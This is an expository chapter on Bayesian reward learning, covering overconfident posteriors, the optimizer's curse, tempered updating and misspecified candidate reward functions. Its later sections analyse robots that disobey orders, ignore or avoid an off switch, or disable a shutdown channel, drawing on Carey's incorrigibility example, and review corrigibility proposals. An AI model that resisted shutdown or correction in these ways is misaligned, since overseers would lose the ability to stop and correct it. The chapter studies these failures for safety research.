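The delivery robot goes round the garden when it is 90% sure that its owner cares only about speed, and straight through when it is 94% sure, so choosing well depends on those percentages being accurate. They are calibrated if they match how often the robot is right. Of the owners it is 90% sure about, nine in ten should care only about speed. A posterior is overconfident if it gives some candidates more probability than the evidence warrants. For example, the robot might be 99% sure that each owner in a group cares only about speed, even though one in ten of them also cares about the flowers.

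### The overconfident delivery robot

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 for $R_1$, but the robot may assign it a higher probability. The detour is worth 6 in every case, and the owner still answers truthfully.

| Robot's belief in $R_1$ | Apparent worth of the shortcut | Apparent value of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 0.98 | 8.8 | 1.12 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 0.56 |

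Suppose a phone call reduces the reward by 1 point. The robot that is 99% sure the flower bed doesn't matter takes the shortcut without calling. It expects 9.4 points but averages 4, because the flower bed it ruins matters in one garden out of ten. The calibrated robot calls and averages 8.6.

A robot that is 95% sure is overconfident too, but it still calls, so it also averages 8.6. Because the robot can ask, overconfidence does no harm until its belief passes about 98.2%. Without a phone, overconfidence does harm as soon as the belief passes 93.3%, because the robot then switches to the shortcut and averages 4 instead of 6.

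Overconfidence changes the robot's action here because it changes the mean reward function. The candidate with the ruined flowers lowers the shortcut's expected reward by 5 points if its probability is 10%, but by only half a point if its probability is 1%. The more catastrophic a candidate is, the more an error in its small probability matters.

Overconfidence can also shrink the posterior's standard deviation without changing its mean. In the off-switch game, a robot whose belief about an action's benefit had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 gained 0.83 by deferring to a rational human. If the robot wrongly thinks the standard deviation is 5, it still acts correctly when there is nobody to consult, so those choices don't reveal the error. But it calculates that deferring would gain only 0.04, so it won't defer if there is a penalty of 0.5 for doing so, even though it should.

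An overconfident posterior can stall learning, as an experiment by Bajgar and colleagues shows. Several methods chose where to request up to 30 further demonstrations in a gridworld. AVRIL, whose posterior over rewards is too narrow, stopped improving after about ten requests, while Bajgar and colleagues' calibrated method nearly matched the slow, accurate sampler. With a fixed set of demonstrations, AVRIL's policy scored −22, which is worse than acting at random. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain that score, because AVRIL's estimates of the mean were also wrong.

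### Measuring calibration

Researchers can't tell from one garden whether a belief of 99% was too high, so they check many predictions at once. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) sorts predictions about people's preferences into ten bins by probability and compares the probabilities in each bin with how often the predictions were right. It also uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

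A robot can score well on such tests and still earn much less reward than a calibrated one. Suppose nine owners in ten care only about speed. A robot that always gives a 90% probability that its owner is one of them has a Brier score of 0.090 and an average reward of 8.6. A robot that always gives 99% has a slightly worse Brier score, 0.098, but an average reward of only 4.

Predicting behaviour well also doesn't guarantee calibrated beliefs about rewards. In the gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues, AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true value 73% of the time for the expert's action probabilities, but only 52% of the time for rewards. A researcher who could observe only the expert's actions would have underestimated the problem. Researchers studying real people are usually in that position, because nobody can look up a person's true reward function.

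### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose that several options are all truly worth 0, and that each estimate has an independent error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.85 with 3 options, about 1.5 with 10, and about 2.5 with 100.

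The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart, because the highest estimate then often belongs to the best option. With three options, the chosen one is overrated by 0.54 on average if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and by 0.07 if they are three standard deviations apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original article, which gave 0.22 for the one-deviation case because of a simulation error.

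If every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice in expectation, though the agent tends to get less reward than it estimated. If some estimates are noisier than others, the agent can choose a worse option. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest is 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 5 fewer coins than the correctly labelled box holds.

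Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and choose by the posterior mean. To see why this works, write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$, $V$ for all the noisy estimates and $\hat v_i=\mathbb{E}[\mu_i\mid V]$ for the posterior mean. The winner $i^*$ is the option with the highest $\hat v_i$. Once we know $V$, we know which option wins, so conditioning on the choice adds nothing:

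$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}\mid V]=\hat v_{i^*}$$

On average, the winner is worth exactly what the agent expected. The expected-reward rule therefore escapes the curse, provided that the posterior is correct.

An overconfident posterior only partly corrects for noise in the estimates. Suppose the true values and the noise both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correct posterior mean is then half the estimate. An agent that thinks the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5 multiplies the estimate by 0.8.

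| Number of options | Average true value of the winner | Correct posterior mean | Overconfident posterior mean | Raw estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.74 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.84 | 3.55 |

With ten options, the overconfident agent would typically turn down a guaranteed reward of 1.5 for an option worth 1.09. Its error grows with the number of options. An agent that plans a whole policy searches through far more than a hundred policies, but the effect is limited because similar policies share most of their errors.

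The curse may have affected the gridworld results. The policy that was best on average under the accurate sampler's posterior had an expected score of 112 but scored about 75 under the true rewards, even though the sampler's intervals were well calibrated. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, which divides by the best achievable true reward in each gridworld. The prior may also have contributed, because it treated all squares alike, whereas the program that generated the gridworlds ended the episode at the squares with the highest rewards. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that good intervals for single squares don't guarantee a good forecast for the chosen policy.

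### Where overconfidence comes from

A rationality parameter that is too high makes every choice look like stronger evidence than it is. In the lawn-route example, doubling $\beta$ from 1 to 2 squares the odds in favour of $R_1$, from 9:1 to 81:1, which is enough to stop the robot from phoning.

Counting the same evidence twice has the same effect. Suppose the robot shows the owner the two routes again, and the owner, who misread the map the first time, misreads it the same way. The second answer adds no information, but a robot that multiplies the two likelihoods also arrives at odds of 81 to 1. This mistake is easy to make in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The usual likelihood, used in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), multiplies the probabilities of all the demonstrated actions, as if the person chose afresh at each step. Someone who picks a bad route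 at the start and follows it for ten steps has made one mistake, but the formula may count it as ten.

The method used to compute the posterior can also make it overconfident. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 under nearly every candidate reward function and −5,000 under one candidate that has a probability of 0.1%. Its expected reward is about 5, so a detour worth 6 is better. If the robot draws 1,000 independent samples from the posterior, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the catastrophic candidate, in which case the shortcut seems to be worth 10.

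Methods that fit a simple distribution can miss the tails more systematically. In a gridworld with nine squares, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five squares, where it should have been between 40 and 64. The result depended heavily on a setting, here 0.2, that controls how closely the rewards must agree with AVRIL's single estimate of the Q-values. Raising it to 0.5 removed nearly all uncertainty in eight of the nine squares, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

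Training data can lose information about confidence before inference begins. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that the standard loss for training reward models on comparisons treats a preference held with 51% confidence the same as one held with 99% confidence.

### Is it safer to underestimate people's rationality?

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested what happens when the rationality parameter is wrong in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). A simulated person gave feedback on a 10×10 grid with four colours of tile, where the reward function assigned a value to each colour. The feedback was demonstrations, comparisons, or decisions about when to stop a moving robot. After five pieces of feedback, the learner computed a posterior over 1,000 candidate reward functions and planned with the posterior mean. The researchers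 measured regret on a scale where 0 matches the best policy for the true reward and 1 matches a random policy.

One experiment compared three learners. The first always assumed $\beta=1$, the second knew the true value, and the third estimated $\beta$ in a calibration phase, in which the person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. When the person made many mistakes, the learner that assumed $\beta=1$ had much higher regret than the other two, and the estimated $\beta$ worked about as well as the true one. When the person was more reliable than the learner assumed, regret barely changed.

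Part of the explanation is that a high $\beta$ makes the person's mistakes count heavily against the true reward function. If the person picks an option that is $d$ points worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most $e^{-\beta d}$. For a mistake of 2.2 points, this limit is 11% with $\beta=1$ and 1.2% with $\beta=2$. A few such mistakes can reduce the posterior probability of the true reward function to almost zero.

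Underestimating $\beta$ can distort the learned rewards even when the person is perfectly rational. Ghosal and colleagues try to prove that it is harmless in this case, arguing that the true reward function fits the choices best whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. The proof is wrong because a false reward function can fit better. Suppose the true reward function puts the chosen option 1 point ahead of the alternative, and another candidate puts it 5 points ahead. With $\beta=1$, the choice has a probability of 73% under the true function and 99% under the other candidate. In the simulations, underestimating $\beta$ did increase the error in the reward values, although it hardly affected regret.

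Estimating $\beta$ also helped when the simulated person had biases that the Boltzmann formula leaves out. For a person who was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with the estimated one and 0.05 for a learner given the exact biases. Estimating $\beta$ didn't help when the person overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

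In a study with seven people, participants either gave demonstrations by steering under time pressure on a slippery grid, or compared two finished routes without time pressure. Estimating $\beta$ for each kind of feedback significantly improved learning from demonstrations, but made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The largest gain came when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. A robot that overestimates how well people steer keeps asking for demonstrations when a comparison would teach it more. The study is small, and its error bars treat 35 trials from seven people as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

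More recent work largely supports the advice to underestimate $\beta$. Bajgar and colleagues paired four kinds of simulated expert, from random to optimal, with four assumed values of $\beta$, and repeated the experiment 30 times. With little data, their method predicted the expert's best actions most accurately when they assumed the expert was less rational than it really was. The best assumption moved closer to the truth as demonstrations accumulated, but they still concluded that a slight underestimate was better than an overestimate.

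Other researchers have stopped using one value of $\beta$ for all the evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the task its own value, and uses different values for a person's first demonstrations and for later ones in which the robot has asked them to attend to particular features. If the delivery robot's owner wasn't thinking about flowers during the first demonstration, their path across the lawn then says little about whether flowers matter. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set $\beta$ separately for every comparison used to train a language model. A second language model estimates the probability $D$ that the person's answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on an early diagnosis, and the method sets

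$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. Horter and colleagues mostly trained on data in which biased answers outnumbered correct ones three to one, and the resulting models chose biased responses less often than models trained with a fixed $\beta$. The biased answers were simulated, and the method needed a small set of labelled examples to correct the second model's mistakes about particular biases.

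### Tempered updating

If an agent can't tell which evidence is unreliable, it can discount all of it. Tempered updating raises the likelihood to a power $w$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

$$P_w(R\mid D)\propto P(D\mid R)^w\,P(R)$$

With $w=1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and with $w=0$ the agent keeps its prior. If the delivery robot has counted the owner's answer twice, $w=\tfrac12$ reduces the odds from 81:1 back to 9:1, and the robot phones again.

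The right power depends on how badly the model overstates the evidence. If the robot counts the same answer ten times, it needs $w=\tfrac1{10}$. With $w=\tfrac12$, the odds would still be 59,049 to 1. A fixed power also only delays overconfidence. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a general result that, as data accumulate, a tempered posterior with a bounded power comes to make the same predictions as the single best-fitting parameter.

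Tempering also doesn't move the posterior towards the truth when the model is wrong. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that a posterior based on a wrong model normally settles on whichever parameter brings the model closest to the process that produced the data, and that more data generally doesn't help. The agent can thus become certain of a false reward function. Jewson adds that a single power can't in general give every parameter the right amount of uncertainty. For example, if the owner's answers about speed are independent but their answers about flowers all repeat one mistake, a power low enough for the flowers gives too little weight to the answers about speed.

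Statisticians disagree about how to choose $w$. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed in experiments that ordinary Bayesian inference can fail to converge to the best available answer even in simple regression problems. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses $w$ by checking how well parameters drawn from each tempered posterior predict the next observation. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) likewise recommends a criterion from outside Bayesian inference, such as prediction error on test data, because $w$ is meant to correct that inference. Other methods adjust $w$ until the intervals contain the truth as often as they should.

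That last criterion seems the most useful for reward learning, since AVRIL's record shows that predictions of behaviour can look better calibrated than beliefs about rewards. A researcher could apply it using calibration tasks like those of Ghosal and colleagues. The researcher would give people known reward functions, infer those functions from their behaviour, and lower $w$ until the 90% intervals contained the true values 90% of the time. This would work only if people pursue an assigned goal about as reliably as their own.

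However, tempering also weakens sound evidence. Suppose the delivery robot starts from even odds and its evidence justifies a belief of 99%. With $w=\tfrac12$, its belief falls to about 91%, and it behaves as it would at 90%. The table compares the average reward it loses this way with the average reward it loses by being 99% sure when the right belief is 90%.

| | Too confident (99% instead of 90%) | Too cautious (about 90% instead of 99%) |
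|---|---|---|
| Can ask for 1 point | 4.6 | 0.44 |
| Cannot ask | 2 | 3.4 |

When the robot can phone the owner, it loses about ten times as much from overconfidence as from excess caution, which leads to an unnecessary call. When it can't phone, it loses more from excess caution, because it takes a detour that almost no owner needs.

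## What happens when the true reward function is not among the candidates?

Tempering and recalibration only move probability between the candidates that an agent already has, so they do nothing for a reward function that is missing from the list. Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplying them, so a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever people do. But even a candidate that starts at one in a million overtakes its rivals after seven independent answers, if each answer is nine times as probable under it as under them.

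### Converging on the least wrong candidate

When the true reward function is not among the candidates, the agent's probabilities still add up to one, so they are all assigned to wrong candidates. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the candidates whose predictions are closest to the process that produces the data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy).

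For two candidates, the result follows from the law of large numbers. Write $P_0$ for the true distribution of the observations, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the distributions that the candidates predict. Each observation multiplies the odds of the first candidate against the second by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. As observations accumulate, the logarithm of the odds, divided by the number of observations, approaches

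$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_2)-\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_1)$$

If the first candidate is closer, this number is positive and the odds in its favour grow exponentially, even though both candidates are false.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possibilities, a 30% chance of heads and an 80% chance. The relative entropies are 0.087 and 0.223. If the agent starts from even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 30% are

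$$\frac{0.3^{50}\times0.7^{50}}{0.8^{50}\times0.2^{50}}=\left(\frac{0.21}{0.16}\right)^{50}\approx 800{,}000$$

to one. The agent is practically certain of something false, and more tosses will only make it more certain. A coin with a 30% chance of heads would produce 50 or more heads in 100 tosses about once in 45,000 attempts. The posterior gives no sign of this, because it only compares the candidates with each other.

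If two false candidates are equally close, the posterior may never settle, and Berk gives an example in which it doesn't converge. This happens with candidates of 30% and 70% for the fair coin, because the odds between them depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which keeps rising and falling forever. After 100 tosses, a difference of 10 is typical and gives odds of about 4,800 to one. The agent is therefore usually very sure of one candidate, but will later become just as sure of the other.

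Infinite sets of candidates need extra conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, require the prior to put enough probability near the closest candidate and limit how complex the set can be. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives examples showing that it isn't enough for the prior to include the closest candidate.

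A false assumption can be harmless if it doesn't affect the quantity we need. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that someone who fits a regression curve assuming normally distributed errors can still find the right curve when the errors follow some other distribution. With reward functions, we usually can't count on a false assumption being harmless in this way.

### Predicting well and acting badly

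Relative entropy measures how well a candidate predicts what people do. It doesn't measure how good the candidate's recommended actions are.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner cares a little about grass and a lot about flowers. Neither of the robot's candidate reward functions distinguishes between the two. Under $R_1$ only speed matters, and under $R_2$ all plants matter. The robot watches the owner choose between routes of equal length, one of which crosses some grass.

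| Reward function | Chance of avoiding the grass | Shortcut through flowers | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | −50 | 6 |
| $R_1$ (speed) | 50% | 10 | 6 |
| $R_2$ (speed and plants) | 80% | −50 | 6 |

After the owner has made 100 choices, 60 of which avoid the grass, a robot that started from even odds favours $R_1$ by about 4,700 to one, so it drives through the flowers when it comes to the garden. $R_2$ would have given the right action, even though it predicted the owner's choices less well.

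Which candidate is closest also depends on what the agent observes. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to agents whose actions shape their data, and measures closeness relative to the mix of actions they have taken. If the robot had watched the owner near flower beds, $R_2$ would have been the closer candidate. But once the robot has settled on $R_1$, it calculates that asking about the flowers is worth only about 0.01 points, so it may never collect the evidence that would favor $R_2$.

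### Should a robot with a poor model just obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a robot should obey human orders when its list of candidate reward functions may be wrong. In the paper's model, a human gives the robot an order in each round, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Each action $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$, and its reward is the weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(a)$. The human knows the weights $\theta$ but sometimes gives the wrong order, with probabilities given by the Boltzmann formula. The robot has to learn the weights from the orders. The rounds are independent, so the robot gains nothing by exploring.

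The robot's autonomy advantage is its average reward minus what it would have earned by obeying. If the model is correct and the robot acts on the posterior mean of $\theta$, this advantage is never negative, because the robot picks the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders so far, and the action it was told to take is one of the options. With the owner who was right 60% of the time, for example, the delivery robot's autonomy advantage was 0.08.

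If the human never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys. Otherwise, the robot gradually learns the reward weights and eventually follows only the optimal orders. A less reliable human leaves more room for improvement in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn from their orders.

The simulations had 10 actions and 10 features, with weights and feature values drawn from standard normal distributions. The human's rationality parameter was 0.5 (the paper gives its reciprocal, 2). The robot used the maximum-likelihood weights, the ones that make the human's orders most probable, rather than the posterior mean. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot, with a generous cap on the size of the weights, follows the first order whenever some weights would make that order the best one. A robot using the posterior mean may overrule the first order because of its prior. The maximum-likelihood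 robot's actions also stay the same if it assumes the wrong rationality parameter.

When the robot lacked features that mattered to the human, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When it had extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than a robot with the correct features. It still did better than the robot that always obeyed, and eventually reached the highest possible advantage over it. These results concern the maximum-likelihood robot, so they are only indirect evidence about the expected-reward rule.

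This happens because a robot with few features can't explain most orders. With a single feature, an action can be best only if it has the highest or lowest value of that feature. The robot can therefore explain two of the ten possible orders, and it treats the other eight as mistakes. For example, suppose a heating system can set a room to 15, 20 or 25 degrees and assumes that reward rises or falls steadily with temperature. No weight makes 20 degrees better than both other settings. If the owner orders 20 degrees every day, the weight that fits best is zero, so the system concludes that the owner doesn't care about the temperature.

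In a rough calculation for the simulated setup, the best action earns about 4.7 points a round on average, and following the human's orders earns a little over 3. A robot that knows only one of the ten features earns about 1.2, even after learning that feature's weight as well as it can. It would need to know about half the features to match an obedient robot.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds, then checks, for each order, whether a robot that had seen only that order would have followed it. A robot with the right features should nearly always have followed the order. If the proportion of orders that would have been followed is below a threshold close to 100%, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations, the test improved the robot's results when features were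 missing, without worsening them when no features were missing.

However, the test works only if the robot's list of features is short. With ten actions and at least nine features with random values, every action is best under some set of weights. The robot can then explain any order, so the test never detects a problem. A robot that knew only 10 of the 30 features the human cared about would pass the test but earn about 4.7 points a round, while an obedient robot would earn more than 6.

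### A sign error that no order can correct

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a single programming error makes the robot ignore every instruction. The robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth $2-52\theta$. The human knows $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot must infer it from the human's orders. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code has a plus sign where the minus should be.

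| | Risky plan if $\theta=0$ | Risky plan if $\theta=1$ | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | −50 | 1 |
| Reward with the sign error | 2 | 54 | 1 |

A robot with the error prefers the risky plan whatever it believes about $\theta$, so no order can change its choice. The error does harm when $\theta=1$, and the two coincide in 5% of cases. A loss of 50 in those cases contributes −2.5 to the average. In the remaining cases, the human can get at most 2 when $\theta=0$ and 1 when $\theta=1$. The best possible average is therefore

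$$0.5\times2+0.45\times1+0.05\times(-50)=-1.05$$

The game is a loss whatever the human does.

Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help. Being off is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. A robot in the off-switch game defers because it thinks its action might do harm, but the faulty robot rules that out.

Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to shut down when ordered, whatever its calculations show. The human orders the safe plan first. A working robot obeys and earns 1. A faulty one starts on the risky plan, and the human switches it off for a reward of 0. The average is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$. (The human can do even better, 1.45, by ordering the risky plan whenever $\theta=0$.)

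The forced shutdown works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the human could give the order. If it can, the faulty robot will avoid it, and the game becomes a loss again. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because the robot then shuts down even when it is working properly. A subtler remedy is to reward the robot for shutting down by exactly the amount it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for example because the robot can reuse the switch's parts.

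This is consistent with the theorem of Milli and colleagues and the results about the off-switch game. Those proofs show that the robot does well on average according to its own posterior, and they assume that this average is the right one. Here, the robot's beliefs about $\theta$ may be perfectly accurate, but it applies the wrong formula to $\theta$ and treats that formula as certain.

A small doubt about the formula would have been enough to make the faulty robot obey. Suppose it gave the correct formula a probability of 1%, and assumed that the human gives a wrong order 0.5% of the time. Under the wrong formula, the risky plan is always best, so an order to take the safe plan can only be a mistake. One such order would raise the probability of the correct formula from 1% to about 50%. The expected reward of the risky plan would then fall to about −11, so the robot would obey.

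Carey replies that a robot would need this kind of doubt about everything that could matter, including its prior and its discount factor, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable. The paper also gives the example of a robot that can't tell a better action from a worse one and records both as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, so it passes the test for missing features, but it then performs the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot always ignores the off switch.

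### Making the list longer

The sign-error calculation and the simulations in which extra features did no lasting harm both support Russell's argument for a broad prior, but someone still has to think of the features.

Recent work on robots helps with part of this problem. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a feature that people consistently care about is expected to vary little across their demonstrations, so the robot looks for features that vary widely, explains in words what it is unsure about, and asks for demonstrations that address those features. In simulated tabletop tasks and a user study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward function significantly better with these requests than with random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) considers how the robot should then resolve its uncertainty about such features, and allows the list of features to come from an engineer,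 a learning algorithm or a language model given a description of the task. Both methods can recover a feature that the demonstrator neglected, but only if it is on the list they start with.

A longer list of candidates also requires more evidence and makes it harder to notice that the true reward function is still missing, as we saw with the test for missing features.

### Noticing that no candidate fits

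In the coin example, the agent could have discovered its mistake by checking how improbable 50 heads were under its favourite candidate. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a check of this kind into the robot's learning. Their robot doesn't assume a fixed rationality parameter $\beta$. It infers $\beta$ together with the reward weights $\theta$ from the person's behaviour $x$:

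$$P(\theta,\beta\mid x)\propto P(x\mid\theta,\beta)\,P(\theta,\beta)$$

If some candidate explains the behaviour well, the posterior favours that candidate with a high $\beta$. If the person looks erratic under every candidate, the posterior favours low values of $\beta$ for all of them, which suggests that the person cares about something the robot doesn't know about. (The weights have a fixed length, because behaviour alone can't separate their scale from $\beta$.)

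To test this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which was not one of the features, the robot spread its probability over all the candidates and inferred a low $\beta$.

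The method failed when the person started in a different position, although the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also kept clear of the laptop, and the robot concluded from one of these, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other people's paths went straight past the laptop, but it still favoured the laptop explanation most.

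Bobu and colleagues also developed a faster version for a robot that learns while someone pushes it. It compares the effort of the push with the least effort that would have produced the same change in the known features. If someone pushes the arm straight down, they probably want it closer to the table. If they twist the cup upright and happen to lower the arm as well, the push is an inefficient way of lowering it, so the robot hardly changes its weights. In a study with another 12 participants, this robot had significantly lower regret than one with a fixed $\beta$ when people corrected a feature it didn't know about, but not when it knew the feature. Participants reported less unwanted learning but didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task, which makes sense because the method can't teach it what the correction meant.

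A robot that detects a misfit must still decide how to respond. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey orders that it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot might stop and ask, or dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing it is reasonable if the person nudged the arm by accident, but dangerous if they are trying to stop a faulty robot. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse, and the robot can't judge that using a reward function it has reason to doubt.

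The method also assumes that a person's behaviour will look erratic if the true reward function is not on the list. If the list is rich enough, some false candidate will fit almost any one or two demonstrations, so the robot needs many varied ones. And the robot can't tell from a low $\beta$ whether a feature is missing or its model of human behaviour is wrong.

### Making correction independent of the reward

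Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes goals meant to ensure this. The agent gets separate scores for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights that put deference first and the task last. Benavoli and colleagues, with a similar aim, give shutdown instructions absolute priority, whereas Nayebi uses large finite weights.

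Suppose that task rewards lie between −54 and 54, which covers Carey's example. Weights of 219, 150, 110, 109 and 1, in the order above, satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the impact score can drop by a full point. The deference score is 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting alone, so acting alone loses $2\times219=438$ points. It could gain at most $220+109+108=437$ points from the truthfulness, impact and task scores together. Carey's faulty robot would therefore wait for approval, however highly it rated the risky plan.

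The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the safety scores rather than the task reward. According to the abstract, the agent can learn each score with a small mean squared error, but the theorem assumes that the total error is small for every possible history. A sign error in the deference score would violate that assumption, and so would a score that is accurate in training but wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

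Although the theorem about agents that plan over many rounds seems broad, it can apply only to agents with a discount factor below 1/9, which value reward in the next round less than a ninth as much as reward in the present one. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward. One of the margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times that weight, so the condition requires $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)<1$, or $\gamma<1/9$.

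Waiting for approval helps only if the human makes good use of the veto. Nayebi proves that an agent can accept correction and still do harm on average. To show that people benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human always switches the agent off when the available information suggests the action is worse than shutdown, and that being off does no harm on average.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to modify almost any goal, including a wrong one, so that an agent accepts being shut down or given a new goal. The agent can refuse either without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value the original goal would assign if the agent refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose going straight to a target and refusing to shut down is worth 10, and taking a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting shutdown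 is worth 10.1, more than any alternative. The agent must also choose each action only for its immediate reward, because otherwise it would want to protect its future rewards. In gridworlds, agents trained this way accepted shutdown in cases where agents with standard training resisted it.

This approach assumes that the agent can predict what would happen if it refused, and that corrections arrive through a channel the designers have chosen. Hudson also notes that the agent has no strict reason to leave the channel intact if it loses nothing by disabling it, so designers should make sure that the agent would lose at least a little. If disabling the channel brought a small benefit, as in Carey's example of the reused switch, the agent would disable it.

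Another possibility is to train deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown during training, in the hope that the system develops a stable disposition to accept correction. This disposition would have to carry over from training to unfamiliar situations, where a missing reward function is most likely to matter.

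## How can a wrong model of human behaviour teach the agent the wrong reward?

Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that holds more. A robot watching the purchase assumes the shopper compared the two.

Suppose the robot starts out considering two candidate reward functions equally likely. Under the first, the shopper likes flashy packaging, so the expensive packet is 2.2 points better. Under the second, the shopper wants more peanuts for less money, so the cheap packet is 2.2 points better. With a rationality parameter of 1, seeing the shopper buy the expensive packet raises the robot's belief in the first candidate to 90%. It should have stayed at 50%, because the shopper saw only the expensive packet and would have bought it under either reward function. If the shopper does the same every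 week, after five weeks the robot's odds in favour of the first candidate are about 60,000 to 1.

The true reward function was on the robot's list of candidates from the start, and the robot applied Bayes' rule correctly. The error was in its model of human behaviour, which it used to interpret the purchase.

### When the robot is wrong about the options

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over all the options the person could have chosen. The robot knows these options in a comparison because it offered them, but in a demonstration it has to guess which other paths the person considered. Freedman and colleagues call a wrong guess "choice set misspecification". They ignore cases where the person does something the robot thought impossible, since the robot can then detect the error and fall back on a safe policy. They sort the remaining errors into five classes, according to whether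 the person could have chosen the best option and how the options the robot assumed differ from the real ones.

| Class | Best option | Robot's list | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | On both lists | Leaves out real options | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | On both lists | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | On both lists | Does both | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Only on the robot's list | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 | 0.64 |
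| B3 | Only on the robot's list | Does both | 2.059 | 6.38 |

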